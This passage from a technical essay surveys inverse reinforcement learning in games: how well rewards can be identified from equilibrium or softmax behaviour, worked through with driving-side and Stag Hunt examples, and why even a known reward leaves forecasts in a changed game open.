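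The algorithm alternates small steps that lower regret by changing θ with small steps that raise it by changing the deviations. After (Left, Left), if the deviating drivers go Left with probabilities p′ and q′, the total regret is

−θ[(1 − p′) + (1 − q′)]

When θ is negative, the deviations move towards Right, and the regret steps then raise θ. Once θ is positive, the deviations return to Left and θ stops changing. A search that starts at θ = −1 therefore ends at some non-negative value, and a search that starts at θ = 5 with no deviation stays there. Both answers are correct because every non-negative θ has zero regret.

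For one-shot games with rewards linear in θ, the method finds parameters with regret at most ε in about 1/ε² steps. The observer needs a procedure that returns the payoffs and their gradients for any policies and parameters. For Markov games, Goktas and colleagues assume a differentiable simulator that plays out the game and returns the rewards, transition probabilities and gradients. Their bound is then on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ steps, which is ten billion at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants.

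If the observer has records of play but not the policies, the algorithm must also find an equilibrium that could have produced those records. Goktas and colleagues call the resulting parameters and policies a simulacrum. The problem is no longer convex, so the algorithm may stop at a local solution. The algorithm also selects an equilibrium by how well it fits the data, so zero payoffs are again consistent with any behaviour unless the observer excludes them.

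Their measure of fit, the expected squared difference between a simulated observation and a recorded one, favours behaviour with too little randomness. If drivers went Left in 60% of recorded meetings, a simulation that always goes Left has an error of 0.4, while one that goes Left 60% of the time has an error of 0.48.

Goktas and colleagues report that their method predicted Spanish electricity prices better than ARIMA, a standard time-series model. This is evidence that the forecasts are useful, but it does not show that the inferred payoffs are correct. They state that they do not try to recover the true parameters, which would require each set of parameters to produce a different equilibrium. Even games with a unique equilibrium usually do not meet this condition.

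### The same equilibrium in a different game

Freihaut and Ramponi study the whole set of rewards that fit, called the feasible reward set. When the observed equilibrium involves no randomising, every feasible reward has the form

Rᵢ(s, a) = Vᵢ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) − Aᵢ(s, a)

for some value function Vᵢ. The term Aᵢ is the cost of deviating. It is zero when everyone plays their part and must be at least zero when only player i deviates. When other players deviate, it can be any number. (The lemma in Freihaut and Ramponi sets it to zero in that last case, but this would rule out their own examples.)

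Their examples use the Stag Hunt, in which both hunting stag (worth 3 to each hunter) and both hunting hare (worth 1) are equilibria. An observer who sees only (Stag, Stag) cannot rule out either of these games:

| Feasible rewards | Both Stag | Hunter 1 Stag, hunter 2 Hare | Hunter 1 Hare, hunter 2 Stag | Both Hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **Game B** | 2, 2 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

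In game A, stag is always the better choice, so (Stag, Stag) is the only equilibrium. In game B, either hunter can switch to hare without lowering its own payoff, and the other still does best by hunting stag, so (Hare, Stag) and (Stag, Hare) are also pure-strategy equilibria. Neither game has the true game's (Hare, Hare) equilibrium.

Freihaut and Ramponi therefore propose requiring a reward to fit all of the true game's equilibria. In the driving game, this would show that everyone driving on the right is worth as much as everyone driving on the left, but an observer in Britain sees only the left-hand equilibrium.

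They also work out how many samples are enough to estimate the feasible set. The observer must be able to sample transitions from any state and joint action. For two players with entropy-regularised rewards, the number is of order

γ² R_max² |S||A||B| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴)

up to logarithmic factors. Here |S|, |A| and |B| are the numbers of states and of each player's actions, ε is the allowed error measured by the Nash gap, and Δ is a lower bound on the probability of every action. The bound without entropy has the same form but no Δ. If the rarest action has probability 7.1%, as in the driving game at θ = 3, the extra factor is about 39,000, and at 1% it is 100 million. Even a perfect estimate of the feasible set would not say which of its members is the true reward.

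### What one agent's softmax policy leaves open

Softmax behaviour gives the observer equations instead of inequalities, since the probability of every action carries information. With λ = 1, a soft-optimal policy satisfies log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The policy does not determine V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for any function V of the state, this formula gives a reward that produces exactly the observed policy and has V as its value function. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown values. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers and leaves n degrees of freedom.

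If two rewards produce the same policy and h is the difference between their value functions, the rewards differ by

h(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′)

This change to the reward is the potential-based shaping that Gleave and Toyer describe, averaged over next states. An agent that seems to choose an action for its immediate reward may instead be choosing it for the state it leads to.

Suppose route A gives a driver 0.5 less reward than route B but leads to a car park worth 1.5 more at the next step. With γ = 0.9, the advantage of A over B is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.85, so the driver takes A 70% of the time. A driver who gets 0.85 more reward from route A itself and doesn't care about parking behaves in the same way. Each reward has only one soft-optimal policy, but both rewards have the same one here, so an observer can't tell from the policy which reward the driver has.

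### Seeing the agent somewhere else

Cao and colleagues show that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant by observing behaviour under the same reward with two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. At γ = 0.5, the driver who wants the better car park has an advantage of only 0.25 for route A and takes it 56% of the time, while the driver who enjoys the route still takes it 70% of the time. If the transitions change instead, so that the better car park is full half the time and the driver then has to use the other one, the first driver takes route A 54% of the time and the second again takes it 70% of the time.

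In general, each environment gives its own formula for the same reward, so the observer can set the two equal:

log π₁ + V₁ − γ₁P₁V₁ = log π₂ + V₂ − γ₂P₂V₂

There is one such equation for each state and action, and the unknowns are the 2n values in V₁ and V₂. If the equations leave only an overall constant free, the reward is identified up to that constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning (2022)* describes how identification can fail, because two different rewards may become identical after one round of shaping in each environment. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2022)* extends the analysis to three environments. But if the reward may also depend on the next state, shaping cannot be detected in any environment with the same discount factor.

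Assumptions about the reward can replace a second environment. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which a reward that depends only on the state is identifiable. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning (2025)* instead assumes that the reward is sparse or has low rank. But a false assumption gives a wrong answer. If an observer of the driver with the better car park assumed that the routes themselves had equal rewards, they would infer that the car park is worth 0.94 more, when it is actually worth 1.5 more.

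### What the other players hide

In a game, a player's softmax policy depends only on its average reward against the others' policies. In a one-shot game with λ = 1,

Σ_b π₂(b) R₁(a, b) = log π₁(a) + c

where c is the same for all of player 1's actions. With n₁ and n₂ actions, this gives n₁ − 1 equations for n₁n₂ rewards. In the driving game, three of driver 1's four rewards remain free.

Part of this freedom comes from reward terms that depend only on the other player's action. If driver 1 receives a bonus whenever driver 2 goes Left, the bonus is the same whatever driver 1 does, so it never affects driver 1's choice. The bonus therefore leaves the equilibria unchanged and can't be inferred from choices in a one-shot game, but it affects how well off the drivers are.

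Other changes to the reward cancel only at the observed policies. Let u be what driver 1 gains by choosing Left over Right when driver 2 goes Left, and v the same gain when driver 2 goes Right. If both drivers keep left 92.9% of the time, the observer learns only that

0.929u + 0.071v = 2.57

The table shows three solutions. The last two columns give the number of logit equilibria when both drivers have each solution's reward, and how often one such driver would go Left if traffic were split evenly between the sides.

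| What the driver wants | u | v | Logit equilibria | Left in evenly split traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **To match on either side** | 3 | −3 | 3 | 50% |
| **To match on the left** | 2.77 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| **To drive on the left, matched or not** | 2.57 | 2.57 | 1 | 93% |

In a Markov game, this ambiguity adds to the one from reward shaping, because the observer learns only the average reward in each state, and only up to an unknown value function.

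The three drivers would respond differently to evenly split traffic. Observing driver 1's responses to any two different mixtures of traffic gives two equations, which determine u and v. Only the terms that depend solely on the other driver's action remain undetermined.

One equilibrium of Freihaut and Ramponi's Stag Hunt can give both equations. They assume that the hunters have the same reward table but different known noise levels, so each faces a different mixture. From the hunters' stag probabilities of 0.78 and 0.89, an observer can infer that matching the other's choice is worth about 3 for stag and about 1 for hare, which rules out games A and B. If the hunters were equally noisy and followed the same policy, the two equations would be identical.

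Bergerault and colleagues study an observer who can choose the mixture. In their games, a leader commits to a policy, a follower responds with a softmax policy, and the leader wants to learn enough about the follower's reward to plan well. They prove that in some games no algorithm can guarantee, with probability above one half, that the leader's loss falls below a fixed positive amount if the leader never varies its policy, no matter how long it observes the follower.

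The remedy is to choose each new policy so that the follower's response is as informative as possible about what remains uncertain. After a warm-up phase, the leader's loss falls in proportion to 1/√K with K observations, and no algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. In a simulation of rangers and poachers, the method did about as well as or better than all the other methods tested, including those that learned from a known equilibrium. However, the warm-up that the theory requires grows exponentially with the product of λ and the size of the rewards.

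An observer who has only recordings cannot choose the players' policies but may find natural variation in them. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems (2025)* proposes observing each agent in two groups whose other members make the environment behave differently. If an agent cares only about itself, this can identify its reward up to a constant. If it also cares about the others' rewards, the observer has to identify those too.

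Structural assumptions can also help identify the reward. In a zero-sum game, both players' policies carry information about the same reward. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* gives rank conditions under which the policies determine that reward, and its method returns a set of feasible rewards when the conditions fail. Freihaut and Ramponi show that a zero-sum reward is identifiable up to a constant if it is the sum of one term for each player's action. But in a one-shot game, this assumption means that neither player's best action depends on what the other does. In the table, only the driver who wants to drive on the left regardless of the traffic fits this assumption.

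### Forecasting a changed game

Cao and colleagues want to identify the true reward because a reward that merely reproduces old behaviour may fail when circumstances change. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy because people's decision rules change with policy. The true reward and the new environment are enough to forecast what a single soft-optimal agent will do, but they may not be enough in a game.

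Suppose the observer has correctly learned that drivers who keep left have θ = 3, and a new road design then raises the reward for matching on the right from 3 to 4. At λ = 1, the probability p that each driver goes Left must satisfy

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(7p − 4)))

This has three solutions: 92%, 68% and 2%. If conventions persist, drivers will still keep left. If players move to the equilibrium with the highest total reward, as in one of Lin and colleagues' five cases, almost everyone will keep right. Both forecasts use the same reward, so knowing the reward exactly does not determine which is correct. The observer again needs a selection rule, this time to predict behaviour that no one has recorded.

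An incorrect reward can hide this uncertainty. If the observer had concluded that drivers prefer the left, with u = v = 2.57, the new design would have only one equilibrium, in which they keep left 92% of the time. That forecast would be right if the convention persisted, but the observer would have no indication that drivers might switch sides.

It is reasonable to assume that conventions persist after a small change, but they cannot always do so. Once the reward for matching on the right exceeds about 5.5, the left-hand equilibrium disappears and only the right-hand one remains. The assumption also doesn't help with games that have no history, such as the first meetings between delivery robots on a pavement.

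An observer can make some forecasts without a rule for selecting among equilibria. A single driver entering traffic where a known share of drivers uses each side of the road has only one soft-optimal response, and so does a follower in Bergerault and colleagues' games once the leader has committed to a policy. The observer still needs the correct reward but does not have to predict how several players will coordinate.
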